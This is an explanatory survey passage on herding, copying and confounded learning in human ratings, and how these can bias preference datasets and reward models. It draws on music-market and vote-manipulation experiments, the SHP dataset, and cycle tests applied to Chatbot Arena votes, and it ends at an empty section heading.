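To measure how much copying changes an outcome, researchers need to know what similar people would have chosen without it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created a website where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly put a fifth of the visitors in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where visitors could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

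The experiment ran twice, with 14,341 people in all and about 700 in each world. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in random order. The second time, visitors to the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

The experiments measured a song's quality by its downloads in the independent group, meaning its popularity without influence. In both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, although its visitors also came from different parts of the recruiting website than those in the first. Salganik and colleagues reported that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely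 well, but almost any other result was possible.

The differences between worlds had levelled off by the end, which suggests that more visitors wouldn't have made the worlds converge. Salganik and colleagues describe this as similar to a cascade but not identical. One difference is that the download counts could influence what people listened to as well as what they liked. Visitors listened to fewer than four songs on average, and half listened to no more than one, so a song could do badly simply because few people played it.

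*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers reversed the songs' popularity ranking, so visitors saw the least popular songs presented as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not happen for the market as a whole.

A single vote on a live website can have a measurable effect. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. It lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers gave 4,049 new comments a false up-vote and 1,942 a false down-vote, according to a news report carried by Observatório da Imprensa, a Brazilian site that covers the media. They left the other comments alone for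 comparison.

In an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, the first person to read a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first reader of an untouched comment. The comments with false up-votes ended with scores 25% higher on average. A false down-vote had no comparable effect, because other users tended to correct it. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the results partly to changed opinions and partly to more people voting, so the final scores don't measure how many readers changed their minds.

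Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tried something similar on Reddit, a large discussion site where votes help determine what users see first. Their program gave thousands of new posts and comments a random up-vote, a random down-vote or nothing, and recorded the scores four days later. After subtracting the artificial vote, they found these average effects:

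| Random vote | Effect on posts | Effect on comments |
|---|---|---|
| One up-vote | 11% higher | No clear increase |
| One down-vote | 5% lower | 37% lower |

Reddit users did not correct the false down-votes. This result may differ from the earlier experiment's because the two sites order comments differently. Reddit places comments with higher scores nearer the top and displays only 200 by default, so an early down-vote can put a comment where few people will read it. Glenski and Weninger contrast this with the site in the earlier experiment, which ordered comments by time alone. The exact percentages call for some caution because a few hugely popular posts and comments strongly affect the averages.

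Asking voters would not have revealed any of this. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on how they voted.

Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2011 that even on factual questions, people's estimates grew more alike when they could see one another's answers, without the group becoming more accurate.

### Which training data are at risk

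A cascade can't start among paid workers who can't see one another's choices. Their labels may still share errors, but hiring more workers at least adds new evidence.

Up-votes and public ratings don't meet that condition. Review sites have a further problem, which Krishnamurthy, Gharehshiran and Hamdi (2014), in *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks*, call "data incest". Suppose someone gives a restaurant a poor rating. A second person reads it, visits the restaurant with low expectations and rates it poorly too. The first person then takes the second rating as independent confirmation and posts another poor one. The site now has three poor ratings, but they all go back to one person's opinion. A similar loop could arise if a developer trained a model on people's labels and then showed the model's suggestions to the people labelling the next batch.

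Group adjudication, in which several judges discuss a disputed case and agree on a label, can make the label more or less reliable. Judges who explain their reasons share their clues, whereas judges in a cascade see only each other's verdicts. If they simply announce their votes in turn, the first speakers may determine the label, especially if one of them is senior. Having everyone write down a verdict before the discussion preserves the independent votes and takes little effort.

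Labels suggested by a model can remove independence even if the judges never see one another's answers. If the suggestion is right 75% of the time and each judge's own clue is right 70% of the time, a judge who knows both figures should accept the suggestion whenever the two conflict. If every judge does so, 101 people will return the same label, and it will be right 75% of the time. Without the suggestion, the majority of those 101 people would almost always be right. Real judges don't defer so completely, but the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study leaned towards a model's answer about as much as its accuracy justified.

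### Preferences from Reddit scores

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) illustrates how much a developer can correct for after people have voted. Stanford researchers built it to train reward models. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects ranging from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair reply to the same question, and the label favours the one with the higher score. A comment's score is one plus its up-votes minus its down-votes.

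Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers used posting times to decide which pairs to keep. They kept a pair if the later comment had the higher score, because it had reached that score in less time. If the earlier comment scored higher, they left the pair out, since the lead might only reflect a head start. This is a sensible correction for exposure, but ELI5, an older dataset built from Reddit, lacks the posting times needed to apply it.

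Posting times can't correct for copying, though. A later comment may overtake a better one because its first reader happened to like it and others followed. In their description of the dataset, the researchers cite the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues and warn that the labels may differ from what users would choose if they voted independently. They also say it is unclear whether visible scores change people's preferences permanently or only for a moment.

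Two features of the dataset could make the problem worse. It includes up to 50 comments per post, so one comment can appear in as many as 49 pairs, and a lucky early vote can affect many labels at once. It also excludes comments with a score below 2, so a good comment that sank after an early down-vote may never have entered the dataset. The experiment on Reddit suggests that a single down-vote does the most damage to comments.

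The researchers suggest training only on pairs in which one score is much higher than the other, such as twice as high, because a large ratio should mean a stronger preference. In an example with cooking questions, this improved the reward model's accuracy on many of the test pairs. But the ratio also grows when voters copy earlier votes. The test labels came from Reddit scores too, so a reward model that had learned which comments attract many voters would do well on them. The same caveat applies to the overall accuracy of about 73% for one of their reward models.

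Reddit scores evidently still contain information about which answers people find helpful. Salganik and colleagues found that better songs were more successful on average even in the eight worlds. In tests by Pukdee and colleagues, a reward model trained on SHP did better than one trained on Anthropic's paid annotations. But nobody can tell from the scores alone which labels an early vote decided. A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds pairs from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, which also displays scores publicly.

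### Telling copying from shared error

Judges who agree on a wrong answer may have copied one another or made the same mistake separately. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which nobody can tell from the verdicts which happened, even if they know the correct answers.

A proposer gives a verdict and a reviewer gives another. Suppose each would be right 90% of the time alone. In the first case, nobody copies, but 80% of the time the two are right or wrong together because they share the same source of error. In the second case, their own judgements are independent, but the reviewer copies the proposer 80% of the time. Both produce the same record while the proposer's verdict is visible:

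| | Agree, verdict visible | Both wrong, verdict visible | Agree, verdict hidden | Both wrong, verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 96.4% | 8.2% | 96.4% | 8.2% |
| Copying | 96.4% | 8.2% | 82.0% | 1.0% |

Hiding the proposer's verdict from the reviewer helps show whether they make the same mistakes because the reviewer is copying or because both are prone to the same error. If the reviewer was copying, the two will agree less often and share fewer mistakes. An error both are prone to will remain, because the reviewer would have made it anyway. A developer who wrongly blames copying will therefore spend money on separating the judges and gain nothing, when the developer needed different judges or better tools.

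Wang also calculates the effect of copying in a slightly larger group, with one proposer and three reviewers who are each right 90% of the time and share an error source on one task in ten. When the chance of copying rises from zero to 80%, unanimous agreement with the proposer rises from 69.1% to 91.2%, but so does the majority's error rate, from 3.5% to 9.6%. When the proposal is wrong, all three reviewers approve it 59.6% of the time, up from 10.1%. Copying is particularly harmful when a developer sends only disputed cases to an expert, because it removes the disagreements that would have prompted a second look. These figures come from a model with an assumed rate of copying, so they don't show how often real reviewers copy.

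A developer can measure the effect of seeing earlier verdicts by deciding at random which judges see them. The two groups will then be alike on average in skill, taste and the pairs they judge, so any consistent difference between them comes from seeing the verdicts. Without random assignment, the comparison is much weaker. Glenski and Weninger describe a study in which Wu and Huberman compared a platform that displayed earlier ratings with one that hid them. Opinions were more often neutral or polarised where ratings were visible, but the two platforms may also have attracted different users.

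The experiments with false votes apply the same principle differently. Aral told MIT News that it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects high quality or earlier ratings that snowballed. Assigning the first vote at random breaks its link with quality, so any later difference must come from the vote. Hiding verdicts also produces independent labels that the developer can use for training, whereas false votes contaminate the data they help to study.

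The less judges copy, the more verdicts the test needs. Suppose judges who can't see an earlier verdict agree with it 70% of the time. If seeing it raises agreement to 90%, about 60 judges in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If agreement rises only to 72%, the same chance requires about 8,000 judges in each group. Even a small rise can matter, because later judges see the verdicts that copying has changed.

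These numbers assume that each judge considers a different pair. If many people judge the same pair in sequence, their verdicts depend on one another, and a hundred verdicts may reflect a single chance outcome. To measure the effect on final results, a developer should randomly assign whole pairs to have their earlier verdicts shown or hidden, then compare many pairs, as Salganik and colleagues compared whole worlds.

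Hiding earlier verdicts from new judges can also correct a cascade that has already happened. Suppose 101 people each had a clue that was right 70% of the time, could see one another's choices, and almost all chose A. Their verdict has an 84.5% chance of being right. A majority of 21 new judges with equally reliable clues, who can't see the earlier verdicts, would be right about 97% of the time.

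## Copying combined with differing tastes

In the cascade model, every judge wants the accurate summary, so a verdict that reflects a judge's own evidence always counts in that summary's favour. When judges also differ in taste, anyone who sees an earlier choice has to guess whether the chooser knew something about the output or just has different tastes. In this section, true quality means a fact about the output, such as whether it has a certain feature, and people may disagree about whether they like that feature.

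### Choices that carry no information

Suppose an AI model has written two plans for a weekend trip, and the judges think it equally likely that plan A does or doesn't involve a lot of walking. Half of them enjoy long walks and half hate them. Each judge skims plan A and picks up a clue:

| Clue | If A has a lot of walking | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a lot of walking | 70% | 40% |
| Suggests nothing either way | 10% | 10% |
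| Suggests little walking | 20% | 50% |

Plan A is slightly more attractive in other ways, so the walkers choose it unless their clue suggests little walking, and the others choose it unless their clue suggests a lot.

| Judges | Choose A if it has a lot of walking | Choose A if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Walkers | 80% | 50% |
| Others | 30% | 60% |
| Both groups, in equal numbers | 55% | 55% |

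Later judges can see these choices but not who made them. By Bayes' rule, a choice of A multiplies the odds that A has a lot of walking by 0.55/0.55, and a choice of B multiplies them by 0.45/0.45. Both ratios equal 1, so the shared belief doesn't change and every later judge is in the same position. A reward model fitted to the choices would score A 0.20 higher than B whether or not A has a lot of walking.

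Smith and Sørensen (2000) named this confounded learning in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*. Unlike judges in a cascade, every judge still acts on their own clue, and the choices stay split. A developer who checked for suspicious unanimity would miss the problem because the disagreement looks healthy.

The missing information is who made each choice. When a walker chooses A, the odds that there is a lot of walking are multiplied by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, while the same choice by someone who hates walking halves them. If the developer recorded each judge's group but later judges still couldn't see it, ten choices from each group would typically shift even odds to more than 40 to 1 in favour of the truth.

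### Why the balance is not a coincidence

A's share can become the same in both cases even if it doesn't start at exactly 55% in each. With 60% walkers, the same choices would give A 60% if the plan has a lot of walking and 54% if it doesn't, so the record would be informative again. That information changes the shared belief, which changes how strongly each group responds to its clues, and the belief can drift until the two groups' responses cancel out.

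Suppose that clues range from worthless to nearly conclusive. Let x be the probability of a lot of walking that a clue would justify by itself. Such a clue turns up with density 2x if the plan has a lot of walking and 2(1 − x) if it doesn't. Walkers choose A if they think the probability of a lot of walking is at least one third, and the others choose A if they think it is at most two thirds. With equal groups, the responses cancel out at a shared belief of 50%. With 60% walkers, they cancel out at about 65%. They cancel out at some shared belief for any share of walkers between 20% and 80%, which is why Smith and Sørensen could call the possibility robust.

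Now suppose the groups are equal and judges start out thinking that a lot of walking is two thirds likely. In this example the shared belief can never fall below 50%, and it can settle only there or at certainty. Bayesian beliefs don't rise or fall on average, so the final belief must average two thirds. It therefore ends at 50% with probability 2/3 and at certainty with probability 1/3. This means the judges find out half the time if the plan has a lot of walking, and never if it doesn't.

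Hiding the earlier choices would have preserved the information. Judges who all kept their initial belief would choose A 60.5% of the time if the plan has a lot of walking and 69.5% if it doesn't. About 300 independent choices would distinguish the two cases with a 5% chance of error, although the developer would need to know the mix of tastes and the quality of the clues. When judges can see earlier choices and their belief settles at 50%, they choose A two thirds of the time in both cases.

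This happens in the example even though some clues are nearly conclusive, so strong evidence doesn't prevent it. Strong evidence does help when everyone wants the same thing, because someone with very strong evidence will eventually break a mistaken consensus. Smith and Sørensen also describe another failure that can occur when evidence is limited, in which groups with opposed tastes each settle into their own herd.

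### When different tastes help people learn

The walkers and the others respond to the same news in opposite directions. Lobel and Sadler (2016), in *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, point out that Smith and Sørensen's result depends on these opposite responses. If instead everyone prefers the accurate summary, but some need more convincing than others to choose A, differing tastes can keep a group from getting stuck in a cascade.

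In the earlier cascade example, with clues that are right 70% of the time, a judge who has seen two verdicts for A chooses A even with a clue for B, because the odds still favour A by 2.3 to 1. Suppose one judge in ten likes B's style and will choose A only at odds above 4 to 1. That judge still follows their own clue, so the next choice will be B 3% of the time if A is accurate and 7% if B is. The record therefore remains informative, but learning is slow because each choice carries about 1/22 as much evidence as an independent verdict would.

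As the evidence for A builds up, only judges with a stronger liking for B keep using their own clues. Learning continues indefinitely if tastes vary enough that such judges always turn up. In *Social learning with private and common values*, Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2006) give each person a private taste and prove that, under weak conditions, the sequence of choices always reveals the truth eventually. They warn, however, that belief can stay concentrated on the wrong answer for a long time and then suddenly switch.

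Their result assumes that everyone can see all the earlier choices. Lobel and Sadler show that diverse tastes do harm when each person sees only a few. In one of their examples, each person sees only the choice just before theirs. People alternate between needing 20% and 80% confidence in an option before taking it, and clues follow the same pattern as in the walking example. However long the sequence, each person is wrong at least a quarter of the time in one of the two possible states of the world. A choice is worth less to a copier who weighs the risks differently than it was to the person who made it, and the copier's own clue doesn't make up the difference.

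Seeing people with similar tastes solves that problem if clues can be arbitrarily strong. But when people can see many others, too much similarity can lead to cascades. This can happen in both groups if people sort themselves into two by taste and never look outside their own. Lobel and Sadler prove that a little contact between the groups prevents this, as long as each keeps seeing new choices from the other.

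A website's designers decide which case applies. A page that shows a running total from a varied public resembles the setting where diversity helps, while a page that shows only the latest reviewer's verdict resembles the one where it hurts. Neither page would help much if some users liked walking and others hated it, because adding more kinds of opposed taste doesn't make it possible to tell which kind of user made a given choice.

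### Is confounded learning fragile?

Wang (2021) argues in *Fragility of Confounded Learning* that confounded learning almost never survives small public changes in what people stand to gain. For example, diners may all know that a restaurant's main dish is worse in winter, when some ingredients are poor.

Belief can settle only where each choice is equally likely in both states of the world. This condition is a single equation, which often has a solution. If a public shock regularly changes the payoff of one option, choices made during the shock must also be uninformative, which adds a second equation. Wang proves that the two equations almost never share a solution. When they don't, choices made either with or without the shock carry some information, so belief can't settle.

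In the walking example, suppose that if A has a lot of walking, walkers gain 2 from choosing A and the others gain 0.5 from choosing B. If it doesn't, walkers gain 1 from choosing B and the others gain 1 from choosing A. These payoffs produce the thresholds of one third and two thirds. On days when everyone who chooses B gets an extra 0.1, the uninformative belief is about 48% instead of 50%.

That difference rules out a permanent stall but may be too small to matter in practice. At a shared belief of 50%, A wins 61.3% of the bonus-day choices if the plan has a lot of walking and 62.1% if it doesn't. Telling these rates apart with a 5% chance of error would take about 42,000 choices, if the belief stayed near 50%. Wang's theorem is about where belief can settle and doesn't guarantee how quickly it gets there.

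The theorem also assumes that there are two types of people with opposed tastes, and that everyone knows their shares, their payoffs and the quality of the private evidence. Everyone must see each shock and know which earlier choices were made during one, and the evidence must vary continuously. The theorem's "almost all" still allows exceptions. Shocks don't guarantee that people learn the truth, because herds can still form when evidence is limited. A developer who could meet all these conditions would find it easier to hide the earlier choices or record the judges' tastes.

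Hidden actions can cause the same confusion even if everyone wants the same thing. *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) considers parents who can see how many children catch a disease but not how many have had the vaccine. Suppose a severe disease infects 5% of vaccinated and 20% of unvaccinated children, and a mild one infects 2% and 10%. If 80% of parents vaccinate against the severe disease and 25% against the mild one, 8% of children fall ill in either case. Accurate private information makes this problem worse because it leads parents to act differently in the two cases, so other people can no longer guess what they did.

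### Reviews by people who expected to like it

Earlier reviews influence who buys a product, and therefore who writes the next review. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, call this the selection effect. It occurs even though reviewers report their own experience after a purchase, which should protect them from herding.

In their model, a customer's satisfaction depends on three things: the product's quality, which is worth the same to everyone; a taste the customer knows in advance; and an element they discover only by using the product. Their simplest example leaves out the last element and makes the product free. Tastes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a good product adds 1 to satisfaction while a bad one adds nothing. People take the product if they expect to be satisfied, and leave a positive review if they are.

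| Shared belief that the product is good | Who takes it | Positive reviews if it is bad | Positive reviews if it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 100% | Almost everyone | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | Three quarters | 67% | 100% |
| Close to 0% | About half | Almost 100% | 100% |

A bad product's reviews are most positive when its reputation is worst, because the only people who still want it are those who would like it regardless of its quality. The share of positive reviews therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what reviewers expected.

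Customers who see the full history know what each earlier customer had read, so they can calculate who would have bought the product and how to interpret each review. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such customers eventually learn the true quality if the keenest ones would buy even a product they were sure was bad. Otherwise, a run of poor reviews can end all purchases and therefore all further reviews.

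Most sites display a summary instead of the full history. Customers can learn reliably from it if some summary figure, such as the share of positive reviews, always differs between good and bad products, whatever people believed when they bought them. In the table, the ranges for good and bad products meet at 100%. If the ranges overlap in a system with two review options, where a better reputation attracts harsher reviewers, learning isn't guaranteed. Adding information doesn't always speed up learning, because it also changes who buys. In the full-history model, however, information about earlier customers' tastes never slows learning down.

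Real reviews show evidence of selection. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Hu, Pavlou and Zhang's finding that online ratings cluster at the extremes. People who value a product highly are more likely to buy it, and buyers with extreme opinions are more likely to review it. *Reviews and Self-selection Bias with Operational Implications* (Chen, Li and Talluri, 2019) finds in a model of consumer choice that self-selection inflates ratings, more so for niche products.

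A developer who collects ratings from a chatbot's users should expect something similar. People who think the chatbot writes bad poetry won't ask it for poems, so most ratings of its poems will come from people who expected to enjoy them.

Websites can add a second layer of selection by showing some choices more often than others. If a site shows 80% of purchases and 20% of decisions not to buy, an even split will look like 80 to 20. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, shows that people who know these rates can correct for them, essentially by dividing each count by its rate. But arbitrarily small errors in what they believe the rates to be can make learning fail, because people may treat the absence of a record as proof of what someone chose. Such errors are likely when a site keeps its ranking formula secret.

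### Similar people choose alike without copying

Outside an experiment, it is hard to know whether people copied each other. Suppose a developer pools votes from two forums of equal size, where 90% of members prefer A in one and 10% in the other, and everyone votes independently. A's overall share is 50%, but two members of the same forum agree 82% of the time. Consecutive voters would agree at the same rate if everyone's tastes were evenly split and each person copied the previous vote 64% of the time.

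*Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (Dvorak and Fischbacher, 2024) traces the problem of separating taste from copying to Charles Manski's work in 1993. People also tend to surround themselves with others who share their tastes, so the choices they see aren't a random sample. And someone with unusual tastes can look like a deliberate nonconformist even when they ignore what others choose. Separating taste from copying requires measuring what each person would have chosen alone and controlling which earlier choices they see.

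Dvorak and Fischbacher ran an online experiment with 174 students at the University of Konstanz. Each student made 60 choices between two paintings and 60 between two answers to a factual question. Students made the first 50 choices of each kind independently. Before each of the last ten, they saw what five others had independently chosen for the same pair.

Students asked to judge the same pair twice might have repeated their first answer, so the researchers predicted each student's uninfluenced choice from other pairs. To predict a student's preference between A and B, they used the student's comparisons of each with C and with D. Students marked the strength of each preference on a slider. If the comparisons with C suggested that B led by 0.5 and those with D suggested 0.3, the researchers predicted that B led by 0.4. They then estimated how far the five visible choices moved students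 away from their predicted preferences.

Both taste and copying mattered in both tasks, but taste mattered more for paintings and copying mattered more for factual questions. In some sessions, an outside evaluator saw all six choices and picked one student to gain or lose €10. A possible reward made students rely more on their own taste, and a possible penalty made them conform more.

The method gives a developer more information than the random hiding of verdicts described earlier, because it estimates each person's taste as well as the average effect of seeing other people's choices. It needs preferences that are consistent across pairs, so its results would be misleading for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The results come from students choosing postcards and answering quiz questions, so they don't show how much copying to expect among people who rate AI outputs.

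### From purchases to pairwise labels

Most of this theory is about people who make one choice or buy one product. Applying it to a reward model's training data takes several further steps.

Confounded learning needs a long line of people who can see what earlier people chose and who judge the same pair of outputs, or outputs so similar that verdicts on one are evidence about another. Paid labelling rarely works like that, because usually only one person labels each pair. Votes on a popular comment come closer, although voters see a running total instead of an ordered list of choices.

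Judges must also have a reason to learn from one another. Diners and travellers have one because they live with the meal or route they choose, but paid workers may not care which option is better. Workers who expect their answers to be checked against other workers' answers have a reason to copy even if they learn nothing from them.

A developer who collects ratings has to turn separate ratings of two outputs into a comparison, which works only if similar people rated both. In Acemoglu and colleagues' example, a bad product with a terrible reputation gets almost 100% positive reviews, and an equally bad one with an excellent reputation gets 50%. A developer who paired the two would label the first as clearly better.

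Finally, judges can learn something that a developer can't learn from their pooled labels. If everyone in the walking example finds out that plan A has a lot of walking, the walkers choose A, the others choose B, and the vote splits evenly. If everyone finds out that it doesn't, the two groups swap sides and the vote still splits evenly. The developer sees the same pooled labels either way, so they can't tell whether plan A has a lot of walking, even though every judge knows.

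## Tests that use only the comparisons

A developer who has only pooled comparisons can still test whether any single set of scores fits the win rates, and how well a model predicts the judges' choices. True quality here means average utility where judges' tastes differ, careful judgement where they share a bias, and the correct answer where a task has one.

### Log-odds around a loop

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. If a single set of scores explained all three rates, A would beat C about 69% of the time. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.201, or about 0.61, instead of zero.

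Scores can fit only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, and Xing proves that this is also enough when the comparisons connect all the outputs. One output gets a score of zero, and each other output's score is the sum of the log-odds along any path from it to that one. The choice of path doesn't matter, because two paths with different totals would form a loop with a nonzero sum, so the scores fit.

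To measure the misfit, a developer can split the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. If judges compared all three pairs equally often, each pair gets a third of the 0.61, or 0.203. Removing it leaves consistent gaps of 0.20 for A over B, 0.20 for B over C and 0.40 for A over C. These gaps imply win rates of 55%, 55% and 60%, each five points away from the observed rate. The usual summary is the cyclic share, which is the sum of the squared cyclic parts (0.124) divided by the sum of the squared log-odds (0.369), or 34% here. With more outputs, weighted least squares finds the split, which mathematicians call a combinatorial Hodge decomposition.

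Chance alone makes loop sums differ from zero. With 100 comparisons per pair, the sum in this example has a standard error of about 0.35, so a sum at least as far from zero as 0.61 would occur about 8% of the time even if a single score were correct. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the standard error is 0.11, and chance no longer plausibly explains a sum of 0.61.

Real datasets have many overlapping loops, so developers use simulation instead of a formula:

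1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to the real votes.
2. Generate artificial votes from the fitted win rates, with as many votes for each pair as in the real data.
3. Calculate the cyclic share of the artificial votes.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the artificial share is at least as large as the real one. That fraction is the p-value.

An older test, from Kendall and Smith (1940), counts the triples of items whose majority verdicts form a cycle. It would find nothing wrong in the example above, where the majorities consistently rank A first, B second and C third. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) compared cycle counting with a test based on the size of the misfit. They simulated contests between 30 items, with ten comparisons per pair and a cyclic component built from two triples. Cycle counting detected the problem 7.8%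 of the time, and the misfit test detected it 81.8% of the time. These percentages don't carry over directly to choices that record only the winner, because the simulated comparisons also recorded the margin.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Xing ran the simulation test on a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes between 64 language models. Each win rate compares two whole models, so it pools many prompts and voters. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then dropped pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. Xing kept the largest group of models connected by the remaining pairs, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes. Fitting scores to 32 models uses 31 free parameters, so the 74 win rates contain 43 independent loops.

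The cyclic share was 4.2%. In 2,000 simulations where a single score per model was correct, the share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of them. The p-value was 0.008, which is good evidence that no single score per model fits these votes.

The misfit is tiny, though. Predicting votes from the best-fitting scores instead of each pair's own win rate loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that loss is noise. The standard statistic for comparing the two fits was 70.6, whereas noise alone would give about 43. The excess is (70.6 − 43)/(2 × 15,001 × ln 2), or about 0.0013 bits per comparison, roughly the loss from predicting a 50% win rate when the true rate is 52%. An error of this size could swap two models with almost equal scores but would hardly affect models far apart. It is also an average, so a few pairs could fit much worse.

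The evidence for a misfit depends somewhat on how Xing counted the votes. Lowering the minimum to 50 votes per pair gave a p-value of 0.046, and raising the minimum to 200 gave 0.008 again. Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakened the evidence, raising the p-value to 0.06.

Xing proposes that cycles appear because judges notice real differences more easily in some comparisons than in others. In line with this, coding prompts had the largest excess, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against an expected 4.5%. But that result had a p-value of 0.088, and mathematical prompts showed no excess, although mathematics can also be hard to check. Xing calls the pattern suggestive and doesn't claim it establishes the cause.

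The same cycles could also arise because voters have different tastes or because some pairs of models faced more coding prompts than others. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, find two common explanations in earlier research: a mixture of consistent rankings, and features that matter in some match-ups but not in others. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that even a single language model's choices can look cyclic because they pool several consistent orderings. Cycles can also occur without judges. For each of the nine NBA basketball seasons they tested, Singh and Davidov rejected the hypothesis that every team has a single strength.

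### When the cycle test can't help

The cycle test needs loops, and Singh and Davidov prove that their tests have no power without them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical preference dataset as a set of prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected output, so each prompt has only one pair and no loop. When one person ranks several outputs for a prompt, the resulting pairs contain loops, but pairs from a single ranking are always consistent with each other, so they can't reveal disagreement between people.

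Even where the comparisons form loops, with one label per pair every observed win rate is either 0 or 100%, which provides little information about the underlying log-odds. Graded answers don't fully solve this. With one graded comparison per pair, Singh and Davidov can separate noise from misfit only if they already suspect a small group of items and can estimate the noise from the rest.

A developer can create loops by pooling across prompts, as Xing did by treating all of a language model's answers as one item. Pooling can also create cycles that don't exist within any single prompt. If the votes on A and B come mostly from coding prompts and those on B and C mostly from requests for poems, the log-odds may not add up even if each prompt has a set of scores that fits its votes perfectly.

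A developer could also train a model that predicts the win rate between any two outputs without giving each a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a design that turns each output into a list of numbers and combines two lists into a prediction, so its predictions can form cycles. The developer could then add up the predicted log-odds around loops of outputs that nobody has compared. But a nonzero sum might come from the model's errors, so the developer would first need to show that this model predicts new choices better than one with single scores.

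Passing the test is weak evidence if there were too few comparisons to detect a cycle. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore starts by assuming that the majorities are inconsistent and rejects this only if the data are clear enough. With the 60%, 60% and 55% win rates above, about 420 comparisons per pair would be enough to conclude that a majority ranking exists. The same data would also reject the stricter condition that a single set of scores fits the win rates. Toyoda's method requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which preference datasets rarely have.

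These tests cannot detect misleading choices that fit a single score, however much data they use. If half the users rank three outputs A > B > C and the other half rank them C > B > A, every pair splits evenly and every loop sums to zero, just as if nobody had a preference. Yet one output could be far better on average if one group cares much more than the other. The judges who all favoured longer summaries also pass the tests, even though their scores ranked the summaries in reverse order of quality.

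### Fitting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for disagreement in a different way. It gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one. In the Gaussian version, each output has a mean μ and a spread s (a standard deviation), and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores.

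Comparisons contain some information about an output's spread because a divisive output does unusually well against strong rivals and unusually badly against weak ones. For example, an output might face two rivals, each with a spread of 1, whose means are one unit below and one unit above its own. If the output has no spread, it beats the weaker rival 84% of the time and the stronger one 16% of the time. If it has a spread of 2, it beats the weaker rival 67% of the time and the stronger one 33% of the time.

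To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use r², the variance of the outputs' means divided by that variance plus the average squared spread. A value near 1 means that differences between outputs explain nearly all the variation in scores. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset of separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels:

| Training data | r², Gaussian version | r², fixed list of scores |
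|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave a clearly lower r² for the mixed data, even though neither was given the instructions behind each label. The model learns from many prompts at once, so unlike a direct cycle test, it also works when each pair has only one label.

The estimated spread can also guide training. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. When they compared means, the model trained on both parts with the fixed list of scores scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time. When they compared a pessimistic estimate, near the bottom of each answer's range, this fell to 13.4%, and the model's accuracy on helpfulness didn't change.

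However, preferences alone don't fully determine the means and spreads. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this for the Gaussian version in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Win rates stay the same if you add a constant to every mean, as with Bradley–Terry scores, or multiply every mean and spread by the same positive number. For example, means of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1 give a win rate of 76%, and so do means of 2 and 0 with spreads of 2. The size of a spread therefore has no meaning by itself, and a developer can't compare spreads from separately trained models. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with extra labels that place each output relative to two quality thresholds.

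Neither change affects r², since doubling every mean and spread multiplies both parts of the ratio by four. But wavering lowers r² just as disagreement does. If A and B are the only outputs and A beats B 76% of the time, the Gaussian version gives an r² of 0.2, whether everyone picks A 76% of the time or 76% of people always pick A. More generally, according to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of annotator.

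There is no natural threshold for a worrying r², because r² also depends on which outputs are in the dataset. Adding some terrible answers raises the variance of the means, and so raises r², even if people disagree as much as before about the rest. r² can also be high when judges share a bias, since judges who all prefer longer answers hardly disagree.

### Held-out accuracy

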